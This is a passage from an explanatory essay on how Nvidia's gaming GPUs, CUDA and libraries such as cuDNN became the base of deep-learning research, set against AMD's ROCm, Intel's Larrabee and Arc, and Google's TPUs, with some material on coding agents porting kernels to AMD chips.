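| Main hardware | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GeForce GTX 680s, with 24 CPU cores |
| Training time | 3 days | "A couple of days" |

The cards were cheap, but the servers needed an unusually fast network connection. A card with 4 GB of memory could hold about 250 million parameters and still have room for the calculations. Calculating the corrections to those parameters for one image took milliseconds, but sending them to another server over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues therefore connected the servers with InfiniBand, a much faster link used in supercomputing. They also gave each card its own region of the image, so that a card needed data from the others only where its region met theirs.

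The best unit in their 1.8-billion-parameter network could tell faces from other pictures with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for guessing. Using all 16 servers, the group trained an 11.2-billion-parameter network in about three days, but its best unit reached only 86.5%. They had made very large networks affordable to train but did not yet know how to make them perform better.

The paper gives no prices. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) repeated an estimate from Wired of about $1 million for Google's machines and $20,000 for the Stanford system, a ratio of 50 to 1. The Register attached the $20,000 to the cluster that trained the 11-billion-parameter network, which can't be right. The GTX 680 cost more than $400, according to SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb*, so the 64 cards in that cluster would have cost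 over $25,000 without the servers. The figure is plausible for three servers, whose cards would have cost about $5,000, leaving $15,000 for everything else. The estimate for Google, at $1,000 per 16-core machine, looks low if anything. Google could also use its machines for other work, so neither total is exactly the price of the experiment.

### Why FP32 was enough

All these networks were trained in FP32 or lower precision. Rounding errors that would build up in a long simulation do little harm in training, because each step adjusts the network based on its current output, which already reflects any earlier errors. The step compares that output with the right answer, or with the input itself in networks that learn without labels. Training also starts from random parameters and uses small random batches of examples, so a little more noise from rounding makes no practical difference.

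The Microsoft experiment of 2005 ran into the limit of this tolerance for low precision. Each training step changes a parameter by a very small amount. Suppose a parameter is 1 and the step should add 0.000005. The Radeon's 24-bit format kept 16 binary digits after the leading one, so the next number it could store above 1 was about 1.000015, and the sum rounds back to 1. After 100,000 such steps the parameter should have reached 1.5, but it is still 1. In FP32 the next number above 1 is about 1.0000001, so the small changes add up. Inference doesn't need to accumulate small changes over thousands of steps, and for it Steinkraus and colleagues got identical answers from the Radeon and the CPU.

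This seems to contradict the finding that FP16 is adequate for most deep learning. Later software avoids the problem by keeping a main copy of the parameters in FP32, where the small changes accumulate, and doing the large matrix multiplications in FP16.

Nvidia limited the GTX 580 to one eighth of its single-precision (FP32) speed in double precision (FP64), but neural networks did not need FP64. If they had, training AlexNet on Krizhevsky's two cards would have taken about six weeks, assuming the cards reached the same share of their peak speed, and the network would no longer have fitted in their memory. Two Tesla M2090s would have cut the time to about two weeks, but at roughly four times the price.

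### Did the hardware choose the method?

Backpropagation and convolutional networks were decades old by 2012. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that they had to wait for suitable hardware. She used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the computers and software of its time rather than because it is better than the alternatives. CPUs, which fetch data through a narrow channel, were bad at large matrix multiplications. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. Meanwhile, most AI researchers worked on systems of logical rules, which suited the period's programming languages. Hooker called the arrival of the GPU a "hardware fluke".

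At its theoretical maximum of 6 billion calculations per second, a 2003 Pentium 4 would have needed almost two and a half years to train AlexNet once, which supports her point about timing. Researchers in the early experiments also chose and changed their methods to suit the cards. The Microsoft group dropped SVMs and decision trees before testing them. Coates and colleagues at first got only 300 billion calculations per second from cards capable of over a trillion. They then changed the network so that neighbouring units took input from the same patch of the image, which turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 billion and 885 billion. AlexNet lacked some connections between its two halves because a gaming card's memory was limited.

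Neural networks owed their success on gaming cards to the merits of the method as well as to luck. Support vector machines (SVMs), their main rival in the 2000s, could use GPUs too. In 2008, after CUDA had given programmers freer access to memory, *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (Catanzaro et al.) reported training SVMs 9 to 35 times as fast as a widely used CPU program. That was four years before AlexNet, and the ImageNet competition scored entries on errors, not speed. Neural networks benefited more from GPUs because they kept improving as they grew.

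Google showed that a company with enough CPUs could train a billion-connection network without GPUs. The 1.2 million labelled photographs used to train AlexNet mattered at least as much as its GPUs. The Stanford group already had a network of similar size in 2009, but it was trained on unlabelled images and persuaded few people. Calling this use of GPUs a fluke is also a little strong, because one of CUDA's creators had helped to patent it before he joined Nvidia.

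Hooker acknowledged that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her best recent example is the capsule network, a design meant to help image recognition cope with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. That shows researchers pay a price for leaving the mainstream, but not that capsule networks would otherwise have won. (She also understated the hardware in the Stanford experiment, giving it as two CPU cores and four GPUs.)

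Hooker's argument is stronger for the years after AlexNet. In 2012 neural networks ran on a chip designed for games, and any other method that suited the chip could run on it too. Chipmakers have since added circuits, such as Nvidia's tensor cores, that only multiply matrices. Hooker noted that a new chip takes two to three years to develop and pays off only if its main use lasts more than three years, so designers build for methods that are already popular.

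## How cards on desks became shared skills and software

Krizhevsky wrote thousands of lines of CUDA to train AlexNet. By 2014 a student could train a similar network without writing any code. Caffe, a free program from the University of California, Berkeley, let them describe each layer in a few lines of a text file instead. Caffe was one of several frameworks, programs that handle the parts of training every network shares, so researchers only have to describe what is different about theirs.

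Frameworks opened Nvidia cards to people who could not program them. They also made it likely that the next person would need an Nvidia card too. The process ran roughly like this:

1. A student already had a GeForce card for games, or a teacher supplied one.
2. The student learned a framework that ran fast only with CUDA.
3. The student published the code for a project, with instructions that assumed an Nvidia card.
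4. Someone else wanted to build on the project. On an Nvidia card the code simply ran. On another card it needed repairs, and many people would give up.
5. That person bought an Nvidia card and published more code that assumed one.

Each of these choices was sensible, and nobody had to believe that Nvidia made the best chip.

### From the card to the student's program

Several layers of software sit between a graphics card and a program that trains a network.

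| Layer, from the card upward | What it does | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lets the computer start programs on the card | Nvidia |
| CUDA | Provides the language and tools for writing those programs | Nvidia |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Supply fast, ready-made routines for multiplying matrices (cuBLAS) and for neural-network operations such as convolution (cuDNN) | Nvidia |
| Framework, such as Theano, Caffe, Torch, TensorFlow or PyTorch | Keeps track of the network's layers, works out the corrections during training and calls a library routine for each operation | Universities at first, later also Google and Meta |
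| The student's program | Describes the network and the data | The student |

In PyTorch, which Meta released in 2016, a student can use CUDA without writing CUDA code. Adding the word "cuda" to a line of Python moves a network to the card. When the data reaches a convolutional layer, PyTorch calls cuDNN, which picks a fast routine for that size of image and filter, and the driver starts the routine's threads on the card.

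The dependence on Nvidia therefore sits mainly in the libraries, which another company can replace. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), a survey of supercomputer design, describes how AMD's version of PyTorch calls AMD's own libraries, MIOpen in place of cuDNN and rocBLAS in place of cuBLAS. This version also keeps the name CUDA for the hardware, so on El Capitan, an American supercomputer with AMD chips, PyTorch returns "True" when a program checks whether CUDA is available. A student can move an ordinary network to such a machine without changing the program, as long as AMD's libraries cover every operation the network uses.

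Research code is harder to move to another company's chips because it often contains custom kernels, which are GPU functions written by hand when no library had a fast enough version. Lattner (2025) points out in *How did CUDA succeed?* that FlashAttention-3, which speeds up transformers, was built only for Hopper, the chip generation of the H100. Researchers tend to need custom kernels when they try something new, so the newest ideas are often the most closely tied to one company's chips.

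Many businesses never work at that low a level. Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, said in July 2026 that he hardly discusses CUDA with customers any more, because most of them work in software several layers above it. 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言* (2026), a Chinese news report on the remarks, noted that AMD has an obvious commercial interest in this view. Dieckman was talking mostly about companies that run finished models, which have less use for custom kernels than researchers do.

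### How cuDNN began

Bryan Catanzaro joined Nvidia's research department in 2011 and worked with Andrew Ng's group on the Stanford cluster of gaming cards. He was also writing a small library of neural-network routines. Nvidia's software team panned a prototype he showed them in early 2013, according to Air Mail's *The Tech World's Oppenheimer*. In *Working AI*, an interview from about 2019, Catanzaro recalled that the Stanford results attracted a lot of attention inside Nvidia, which then turned his prototype into cuDNN.

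Nvidia released the cuDNN library in 2014. Its launch post, *Accelerate Machine Learning with the cuDNN Deep Neural Network Library*, said that Caffe with cuDNN on a Tesla K40 trained a standard image network more than ten times as fast as Caffe on an Intel CPU. Most of that gain came from using a GPU, since adding cuDNN made Caffe only 36% faster.

The larger benefit for framework developers was that they could stop tuning their own routines. A routine that is fast on one generation of chips may be slow on the next, so every framework team would have had to rewrite its routines every couple of years. With cuDNN, Nvidia did this work once for all of them. *cuDNN* (2014), the paper that introduced the library, lists benefiting all frameworks equally as one of its main goals. Nvidia let anyone use the library for any purpose, including in commercial products, and by the second version it reported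 that Caffe, Theano and Torch had all built it in.

The same happened with Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, and with PyTorch. Lattner, whose company Modular sells an alternative to CUDA, argues that Google and Meta let Nvidia do this work because their best engineers had more pressing projects. Google was also building its own AI chips and saved its tuning effort for those. Rival chipmakers then had to match a growing set of libraries that Nvidia kept improving. Lattner has a commercial reason to stress how hard this was, but his account fits Catanzaro's statement that Nvidia employed more software engineers than hardware engineers.

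The frameworks came out as the field was moving to GPUs. In the launch post, Nvidia estimated that at least 90% of the teams in the 2014 ImageNet competition used GPUs. Before 2012, no team had entered a neural network trained on them.

### How Nvidia recruited universities

Nvidia had been teaching people to program in CUDA for years before it released cuDNN. In July 2008 it named the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign its first CUDA Center of Excellence and gave it $500,000 for research and parallel computing facilities. Campus Technology's *U Illinois Urbana-Champaign Named CUDA Center of Excellence* (2008) reported that 41 universities were using CUDA, about twice as many as seven months earlier.

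By June 2010 there were ten Centers of Excellence, including Harvard, Cambridge and Tsinghua, and Nvidia (2010) launched further programmes for research groups, teaching departments and programmer certification. A research centre got a contact person at Nvidia and access to training sessions. A teaching centre got textbooks, software licences and GPUs for its teaching laboratory, plus discounts on additional hardware. In May 2011 the company named 35 new centres in 14 countries, including Grinnell College in Iowa and the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka.

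In December 2010, Nvidia (2010) counted more than 350 universities teaching CUDA and more than 100,000 programmers using it, four times its figure from early 2009. Five months later the number of universities had passed 400, according to Nvidia's *Universities and Research Institutions Around the World Embrace Parallel Computing Using GPUs* (2011). These are the seller's own figures, and they could presumably include universities that gave only a few lectures on CUDA.

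The programmes had little to do with neural networks at the time. The 2011 announcement described work on drug doses, polluted groundwater and laser cancer treatment. The ten Centers of Excellence in 2010 did not include Stanford or Toronto, where researchers trained some of the most important early networks on gaming cards. Those groups mainly needed cards they could afford and a language close to C. Nvidia's teaching probably mattered more later, when companies wanted people who could write fast GPU code and universities had been training them for several years.

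### A classroom with six cards

Donated kits could not supply every class, and teachers who had to buy their own hardware had good reason to choose gaming cards. Nathan George, who taught data science at Regis University in Denver, built a system with six gaming cards for dozens of students and staff to share. *Literature Review and Implementation Overview* (George, 2020) explains how it worked and what such a machine costs.

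The students used TensorFlow and PyTorch. A training job in either took over a whole card, so only one person could use a card at a time. George installed SLURM, free software that puts jobs in a queue, and limited how many jobs a student could submit, how many could run at once and how long each could last. Without these limits, a few long jobs could have blocked the system just before a deadline. Teachers got slightly higher priority.

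George also compared prices in April 2020 for two machines with four cards each.

| | Gaming hardware | Server-grade hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 4 GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | 4 Quadro RTX 5000 |
| Price of the cards | $4,396 | $9,196 |
| Price of the rest | $3,449 | $13,419 |
| Total | $7,845 | $22,615 |

Two-thirds of the saving came from the machine around the cards, partly because the server had five solid-state data drives and the cheaper machine had two ordinary hard disks. The server would also have come with better support and warranty. But for the price of one server, a department could buy almost three machines with gaming cards.

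The students got Nvidia's software without having to choose it, because George installed it through Anaconda, a package of Python tools that added CUDA and cuDNN automatically. He thought AMD cards would probably work too, since TensorFlow and PyTorch ran on them easily enough, but Caffe's support for AMD was still experimental. A teacher who wants the examples students download to work for all of them has little reason to take that risk.

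### Taking the code to work

Because CUDA programs run unchanged on gaming cards and server accelerators, a student could take the same code to an employer's data centre. The CUDA compiler can produce instructions in a general form called PTX, which is not tied to any one chip. The driver then translates PTX into instructions for whichever Nvidia GPU is in the machine. Framework users also benefit because cuDNN picks routines that suit the larger chip.

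Nvidia also promises that old CUDA programs will run on new cards. Buck told Computer Weekly that CUDA 1.0 code, written for an early GeForce, still runs on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest server generation. But new versions of CUDA eventually drop support for old cards, so a student with a ten-year-old GeForce may be unable to run current software.

Lattner notes that Nvidia's chips would have been cheaper to make or used less power if the company had designed them separately for each market. But because they shared a design, developers could apply everything they learned on a cheap desktop PC to the expensive hardware. Companies that bought Nvidia servers could hire graduates who already knew how to use them, and those graduates could use their CUDA skills at any such company.

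"Unchanged" means that the code runs and gives the right answer. Getting full speed from a server accelerator often requires changes, such as larger batches or a kernel written for that chip, like FlashAttention-3. Training on hundreds of accelerators also requires code to split the model across them, which a student with one card never has to write.

### Why users attract more users

Economists call this kind of growth a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. A simple rule describes the choice. A person adds up the following for each platform and picks the highest total:

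*value = own benefit + benefit from other users − cost of switching*

A user's own benefit is what the card would be worth to them if they worked alone, minus its price. Other users add further value through code to download, answers to questions and colleagues who can help. The effort of switching is the work of rewriting old code and learning new tools, and it is zero for newcomers and anyone who doesn't switch.

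Suppose that 80% of a research field uses platform A and 20% uses platform B. B is the better product, worth $400 to a person working alone, against $300 for A. Every percentage point of the field on the same platform adds $5, and leaving A costs $150. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Own benefit | $300 | $400 |
| Benefit from other users | 80 × $5 = $400 | 20 × $5 = $100 |
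| **Value to a newcomer** | **$700** | **$500** |
| Cost of switching from A | $0 | $150 |
| **Value to someone who uses A now** | **$700** | **$350** |

Newcomers choose A although B is better, which raises A's share and makes A more attractive to the next newcomer. Each person would get $900 if the whole field used B, compared with $800 if everyone used A, but nobody can move the field to B by switching alone.

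Under this rule, newcomers prefer A as long as more than 60% of the field uses it. At exactly 60%, both platforms are worth $600 to them, and at an even split they would choose B. People who already use A stay until its share falls below 45%, because they would have to pay the switching cost. A network effect can therefore preserve and enlarge a lead, but the platform has to get that lead in some other way. Nvidia got its lead by putting CUDA in every card it sold to gamers and then supplying the libraries.

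A rival can weaken the effect by making A's software run on B. If three-quarters of it did, a person on B would benefit from the 20% of the field on B and three-quarters of the 80% on A. That benefit is worth $400, which raises B's total for a newcomer to $800, so newcomers would choose B. Current users of A would get only $650 after paying $150 to switch, so they would stay. If switching cost $50 instead, they would get $750 and move as well. Recent tools have addressed both compatibility and switching costs.

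### Compilers and coding agents

AMD's main tool for reusing Nvidia's software is HIPify, which translates CUDA code into HIP, AMD's own closely similar GPU language. *UniPar* (2025) notes that many such translators handle only one pair of languages. In mid-2025, moving CUDA programs to other chips still often required manual work, and *HPCTransCompile* (2025) described using language models to translate fast GPU code as underexplored.

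Translated code usually runs, but it may be slow. Nvidia's GPUs process threads in groups of 32 and AMD's server accelerators in groups of 64, so a kernel that assumes 32 can waste part of an AMD chip. Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory found that the fastest kernels on Nvidia chips give different groups of threads different jobs, such as fetching data and calculating. In *AMD GPUs go brrr* (2025), the laboratory concluded that AMD chips needed a different design.

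Compilers avoid part of the problem by writing the kernels themselves. Triton, a language that OpenAI developed, lets a programmer describe a calculation without specifying the details of a particular chip, and its compiler then produces code for Nvidia or AMD. Since version 2.0, PyTorch can generate Triton code automatically from a student's Python. *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Modular's engineers met a two-week deadline to get their own compiler-based software working on AMD's MI355X, a server accelerator they had never used. They could do this so quickly because they had already spent several years building the underlying technology.

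Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs by themselves, have changed more since then. Meta now trains recommendation models, which choose what its users see, on tens of thousands of AMD accelerators. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), by engineers from Meta and AMD, describes agents that compile the translated code, read the error messages and fix the code until it works. If an Nvidia library has no AMD equivalent, the agents can write a substitute.

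After translation, the engineers still had to redesign kernels and change the models to use the larger memory of AMD's MI350X. These changes made training up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port. With them, the MI350X trained Meta's models at an average of 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, a chip of the same generation, although Meta ran the AMD chip at 1,000 watts and limited the B200 to 750 so that air could cool it. AMD's matrix multiplication still lagged behind cuBLAS on unusual matrix shapes.

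Moving inference to other chips is easier than moving training, because a company can tune its code for one finished model and use it many times. Meta had used AMD chips for inference since 2024. Researchers train many trial versions before they settle on a model, and nobody can hand-tune the code for each one, so Zhang and colleagues needed improvements that worked for all of them.

Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to get one internal model's prompt processing, the step in which a model reads the user's text, running at a usable speed on the MI355X. This took about three days, compared with 6 to 12 months by the usual method, and Claude wrote or translated nearly all the kernels. 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's presentation to investors, notes that the work did not cover training or the rest of inference. Even so, supporting a new chip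 normally takes dozens of engineers several months. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, concludes that CUDA matters less if AI can write the low-level code that ties models to Nvidia.

Jeremy Nixon's startup Infinity used AI agents to build a CUDA-like set of software for the chipmaker d-Matrix in ten hours, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. In the same article, Bing Xu, who founded another AI software company, warned that people still have to check and optimise AI-written code. CUDA also includes tools for finding bugs and for making thousands of chips work together, which a ten-hour project is unlikely to match.

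Testing may become the new bottleneck. Shan, Nishball and Xie once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (2026) they give it a great chance if it overcomes problems manufacturing its new server racks and a shortage of GPUs for its own programmers. Agents worsen the shortage because each one needs hardware to test its code on, and AMD has less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for this purpose. AMD's next accelerator, the MI455X, also uses a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so engineers must write and test separate kernels for each. By contrast, Nvidia's Rubin uses nearly the same instructions as Blackwell.

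Nvidia has the same agents, and Buck argued that they speed up the adoption of CUDA because they can draw on its more than 1,000 libraries. Nvidia also keeps raising the performance that rivals have to match. In four months, 400 of its engineers made the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 run four times as fast on the same servers.

Agents have clearly made switching easier for companies like Anthropic and Meta, which can test on large numbers of chips. These results are much weaker evidence about students, because they all come from data-centre hardware. An agent could probably help a student repair a program that fails on an AMD gaming card, and that card would be enough to test the repair. But a student whose code already runs on an Nvidia card has no need to switch.

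## Why other chipmakers did not build the same base of users

Nvidia's route from gamers to AI researchers had three parts: a cheap card that many people already owned, software that worked on that card, and servers that ran the same code. Comparing Nvidia with its rivals gives a rough idea of how much each part mattered. AMD sold millions of gaming cards but often gave their owners poor tools for general computing. Programmers everywhere knew Intel's processors, but for years Intel had no graphics card to sell. Google built fast AI chips and lent many of them to researchers for free, but nobody could buy one to use at home.

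### AMD's software for Radeon cards

AMD started almost as early as Nvidia. On 14 November 2006, six days after Nvidia announced CUDA, AMD (2006) presented Close to Metal, which let programmers use a Radeon's arithmetic units without expressing their work as graphics operations. AMD claimed that programs could run up to eight times as fast this way. Close to Metal exposed the chip's native instruction set, the low-level commands that the hardware carries out. This gave experts a lot of control, but other programmers had to work in something close to machine code when Nvidia was offering a version of C.

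AMD also launched Close to Metal alongside a special board for companies. Tom's Hardware's *AMD launches "stream processor" accelerator board* gave the board's price as $2,600, more than five times that of a Radeon X1900 gaming card. The X1900 could run Close to Metal too, but AMD was not yet promoting its gaming cards for scientific computing.

A fuller set of tools, the Stream SDK, followed in December 2007 and included Brook+, a version of Buck's language Brook. A year later AMD (2008) released a free driver update that switched on Stream in gaming cards people already owned. According to DV Hardware, the update covered the HD 3870, the HD 3870 X2 and the whole HD 4000 series. AMD advertised it mainly with a program that converted video up to 17 times as fast as a CPU alone, so the typical owner would have run finished Stream software rather than written their own.

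AMD's Radeon cards were also common. In the second quarter of 2010 AMD shipped 51.1% of separate graphics chips for desktops and laptops and had 44.5% of the desktop market, according to Mercury Research figures in Tom's Hardware's *ATI Beats Nvidia in GPU Shipment Battle in Q2*. Two years later Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on GeForce cards, and the frameworks that followed were built around CUDA.

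By then AMD had moved to OpenCL, an open standard for programs that run on chips from different companies. A programmer could write OpenCL code on a Radeon and run it on a GeForce. This did not help AMD much, because GeForce owners already had CUDA, and Radeon owners had no counterpart to cuDNN until AMD released MIOpen in 2017.

AMD released ROCm, its current GPU computing system, in April 2016. AMD's *ROCm 10.0* describes the first version as open-source software for high-performance computing, and for years AMD gave gaming cards little attention in ROCm. Official support on Linux, which ROCm was written for, varied widely between generations of cards.

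| Radeon gaming cards | First on sale | Official ROCm support on Linux |
|---|---|---|
| RX 400 and RX 500 | 2016 | Yes, until late 2021 |
| RX 5000 | 2019 | No |
| RX 6000 | 2020 | No, only for workstation cards of the same generation |
| RX 7000 | December 2022 | From October 2023, starting with the most expensive card |
| RX 9000 | March 2025 | By summer 2025 |

In 2021 AMD dropped ROCm support for the RX 480 and RX 570, the kind of cards that students could still afford second-hand. TechPowerUp pointed out that new graphics cards were too expensive for students at the time. When ROCm 5.0 added support for a pair of workstation cards from two generations later, Phoronix expected the related gaming cards to work too, though without AMD's endorsement (*Radeon ROCm 5.0 Released With Some RDNA2 GPU Support*). In a 2023 news report, *AMD*, AnandTech called the results of such unofficial use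 "a mixed bag".

Owners found ways around AMD's official list of supported cards, such as setting a variable that made ROCm treat the card as a different one. Some people ran and even fine-tuned AI models on unsupported cards, but a beginner would have had to know about the trick. In a forum thread called *Sadly, ROCm Remains VaporWare*, owners disagreed about which cards AMD supported.

The problem was partly technical, because ROCm had no equivalent of PTX in these years and its libraries had to contain separate precompiled code for each chip design. A developer quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AMD's software stack remains a weak spot* recalled that the team had expected one instruction set per generation and got three or four. Each extra gaming card that AMD supported made the software larger for everybody, and library files grew past 2 GB.

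AMD's support for its gaming cards has improved since 2023. In October 2023, PyTorch (2023) announced that the RX 7900 XTX, AMD's best gaming card, could train and run models on Linux. The RX 9070 cards went on sale in 2025 without ROCm support, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD's latest ROCm 6.4 release continues to lack RDNA 4 support* reported that ROCm 6.4, released a month later, did not support them either. By ROCm 6.4.2, AMD's *Linux support matrices by ROCm version* listed them among ten supported gaming cards.

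AMD took longer to support Windows, which most gaming PCs run. CUDA had worked on Windows since 2007. TechPowerUp reported in 2025 that AMD planned a preview of PyTorch for Windows in the third quarter of that year. AMD's *Radeon Limitations and recommended settings*, which seems to describe an early Windows version, lists "no backward pass support" as a limitation, so a gamer with that version could run models but not train them.

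Since ROCm 10.0, AMD has built its software for server accelerators, Radeon cards and laptop chips from one set of source code, for both Windows and Linux. AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) lists the RX 7000 and RX 9000 series on both systems. It still omits the RX 6000 gaming cards, although it includes the matching workstation cards. On Windows, ROCm 10.0 came as an archive that users had to unpack by hand, and AMD promised installers for later in 2026.

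Short support periods remain a common complaint about AMD cards. An owner who posts as superkuh estimated that AMD supports a card for at most four to five years after its release, and that support for gaming cards often begins up to a year late. Nvidia had only just dropped its GTX 10 series, which dated from 2016. These are one person's figures, but they fit the table. AMD supported the RX 590, a 2018 card in the RX 500 series, for about three years. A student choosing a second-hand card would have good reason to consider how long each company supports its cards.

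### Larrabee and Xeon Phi

Intel created x86, the processor design that Jensen Huang took as his model for CUDA. In 2005, Intel began trying to extend x86 to graphics with a project called Larrabee, which would put many small x86 cores on one card and add instructions that handled 16 FP32 numbers at a time. Programmers could have used tools they already knew.

Intel had to sell its Larrabee card to gamers before it could build a similar base of users, so the card had to run games well. Games were written for DirectX and OpenGL, the standard graphics interfaces, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD had special circuits for much of the graphics work. Larrabee did more of it in software on its x86 cores. In December 2009 Intel cancelled the launch because the delayed chip would not be competitive (Reuters, *Intel Bails on Larrabee Graphics Chip*, 2009). The following May, Intel said it would not sell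 a separate graphics card "at least in the short-term" (Smith, *Intel Kills Larrabee GPU*, 2010).

Intel turned the design into a product for supercomputers, sold from 2012 as Xeon Phi. Tom Forsyth, one of Larrabee's developers, said that the first Xeon Phi chip was "literally the same chip" as the second Larrabee. According to Forsyth, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Image Claims to Show 2nd-Gen Intel Larrabee Graphics Card*, the chip still had a video output and other graphics circuits, which Intel neither tested nor switched on.

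An early Intel Xeon Phi card cost $2,649, more than five times the launch price of a GeForce GTX 680. Intel sold no cheaper version for PC owners, so a student was unlikely to have one at home, and gaming sales did not help cover the design cost. More programmers already wrote for Intel's processors than for Nvidia's, but this helped Xeon Phi only partly. Existing x86 code could run on the card after recompiling, but it ran fast only if programmers adapted it to many slow cores and very wide instructions. Intel began winding the line down in 2018.

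Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive who had backed Larrabee and later became chief executive, argued in a 2019 interview that Nvidia would be a quarter of its size if Intel had persisted with the project. The Chip Letter's *Intel's Larabee Legacy* quotes a reply from Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer and critic of Gelsinger, who called Larrabee "an unusable disaster" and argued that Intel would have needed software expertise and focus, which it has long struggled to find. The article also quotes a member of the Larrabee team who said the project "was never primarily a graphics card" and that Intel's management did not want to build one, even though another team at the company was eager to.

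That last account weakens Gelsinger's claim most. Nvidia kept CUDA on cards that gamers bought anyway. Intel would have needed several generations of good gaming cards to build the same base of users, and its managers did not want to be in that business.

Intel entered the gaming graphics card market in 2022 with its Arc cards, whose first high-end model, the A770, started at $329. Programmers could use the cards through oneAPI, Intel's system for programming different kinds of chips, and the standard version of PyTorch supported them from late 2024. Students therefore got a cheap Intel card with working software more than a decade after AlexNet, and by then most published code assumed an Nvidia card. Moving work from Arc cards to Intel's servers was also difficult, because Intel's main AI accelerators at the time, called Gaudi, came from a company it had bought in 2019 and needed different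 software.

### Free TPUs for researchers

Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip specialised for matrix multiplication, for its own data centres. It has rented TPUs to cloud customers since 2018 but has not sold them to the public, apart from some small boards that only run trained models.

Google's *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* did, however, offer researchers free temporary use of 1,000 Cloud TPUs, each with 64 GB of memory and a peak of 180 trillion calculations per second. The GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a top gaming card of the same period, had 11 GB. The programme, now called the TPU Research Cloud, also supports PyTorch, Julia and Google's newer framework, JAX.

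According to Google's *FAQ*, researchers apply for TPU time, wait for an invitation and then receive a quota that eventually runs out. Google expects participants to publish their work, send feedback on the chips and pay for other cloud services they use, such as storage, though it says these costs are usually minimal.

People who got in could benefit greatly. Laterre, in *Researcher Spotlight*, says the programme quickly became the "primary infrastructure" for research at InstaDeep, an AI company that used it to develop models of plant and human genomes. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said thousands of people had received free access and had published hundreds of papers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Unveils 4th-Gen TPU Chips for Faster Machine Learning*. Many of these projects could not have run on a gaming card.

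But a grant of computing time spreads skills differently from a card that someone owns, because applicants must already want to do machine-learning research and have a project to describe. Someone who bought a card for games can try a tutorial one evening, experiment for a month and return to it a year later without asking permission. The card also still works after the project ends, whereas a researcher whose quota has expired has to apply again, pay or move the code elsewhere.

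If published code needs a TPU, a student without one cannot repeat the experiment at home. Researchers can avoid this by writing in JAX or PyTorch, which run on both TPUs and GPUs, but then what they have learned on Google's chips is just as useful on Nvidia's. The grants taught people to use large amounts of computing power without tying them to TPUs.

Google has reduced the first obstacle with Colab, a free service that runs code in a web browser. Google's *TPU Research Cloud* says newcomers can use TPUs on Colab without any setup. Colab also offers Nvidia GPUs, so a beginner using it still has little reason to choose the less familiar TPU.

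### Comparing the four companies

| Company | Cheap card people could own | Working AI software on that card | Same code on its servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes, from 2006 | Yes, from the first neural-network experiments in CUDA | Yes |
| AMD | Yes, throughout | Patchy until about 2025 | Mostly, but tuned kernels often need rewriting |
| Intel | Not until 2022 | From the Arc cards, with standard PyTorch from late 2024 | Not on Gaudi |
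| Google | No | No such card, though software works on borrowed or rented TPUs | Yes, because users work on the server chips directly |

AMD is the most useful comparison because it sold the same kind of card to the same kind of buyer, at times in larger numbers than Nvidia, yet few AI researchers used its cards. Having many cards in people's homes was therefore not enough. Researchers also needed software that worked on their current card and would keep working on the next one. AMD has further weakened the route from gaming cards to AI work since 2020 by using one chip design for gaming cards and another for its AI accelerators. A programmer who tunes a kernel for a Radeon usually has to tune it again for the server.

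Other differences between the companies could explain the same result. AMD lost more than $3 billion in each of 2007 and 2008, many times what Nvidia lost in its own bad years, so it had far less to spend on software that brought in no revenue. Larrabee was a poor gaming chip, and releasing it cheaply would not have created a large group of owners if gamers had preferred a GeForce. Nvidia's libraries also arrived just as researchers were choosing their tools, while Arc came ten years later.

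Cause and effect may also run both ways. AMD's neglect of gaming cards kept researchers away, but with so few researchers using Radeons, AMD had little reason to spend money on supporting them. AMD's results cannot show how much each effect contributed. The three columns in the table describe what Nvidia did, so Nvidia naturally fits them best. With only four companies and at least four differences between them, several explanations fit equally well.

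Google has also succeeded in AI chips without a base of gamers. It trains its own largest models on its TPUs and rents TPUs to other AI companies. A company that can hire experienced engineers does not need them to have learned on its hardware at home. The gaming route probably mattered more for students and small laboratories, which had to start with whatever hardware they owned.

AMD now has most of what it lacked, including Radeon cards that run ROCm on Windows. If students start to choose these cards, that would be good evidence that missing software had held AMD back. If they do not, the network effect around CUDA may be the reason.

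## How Nvidia separates gaming cards from server products

CUDA programs run on both GeForce cards and server accelerators, so a company can save a lot of money by filling its servers with gaming cards. Nvidia earns far more on the accelerators and has tried to stop businesses from doing this. It has slowed some kinds of calculation on gaming cards, given them less memory and removed the fast links between them. Since late 2017 it has also used its software licence to forbid GeForce cards in data centres.

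### Why a company would sell a worse product on purpose

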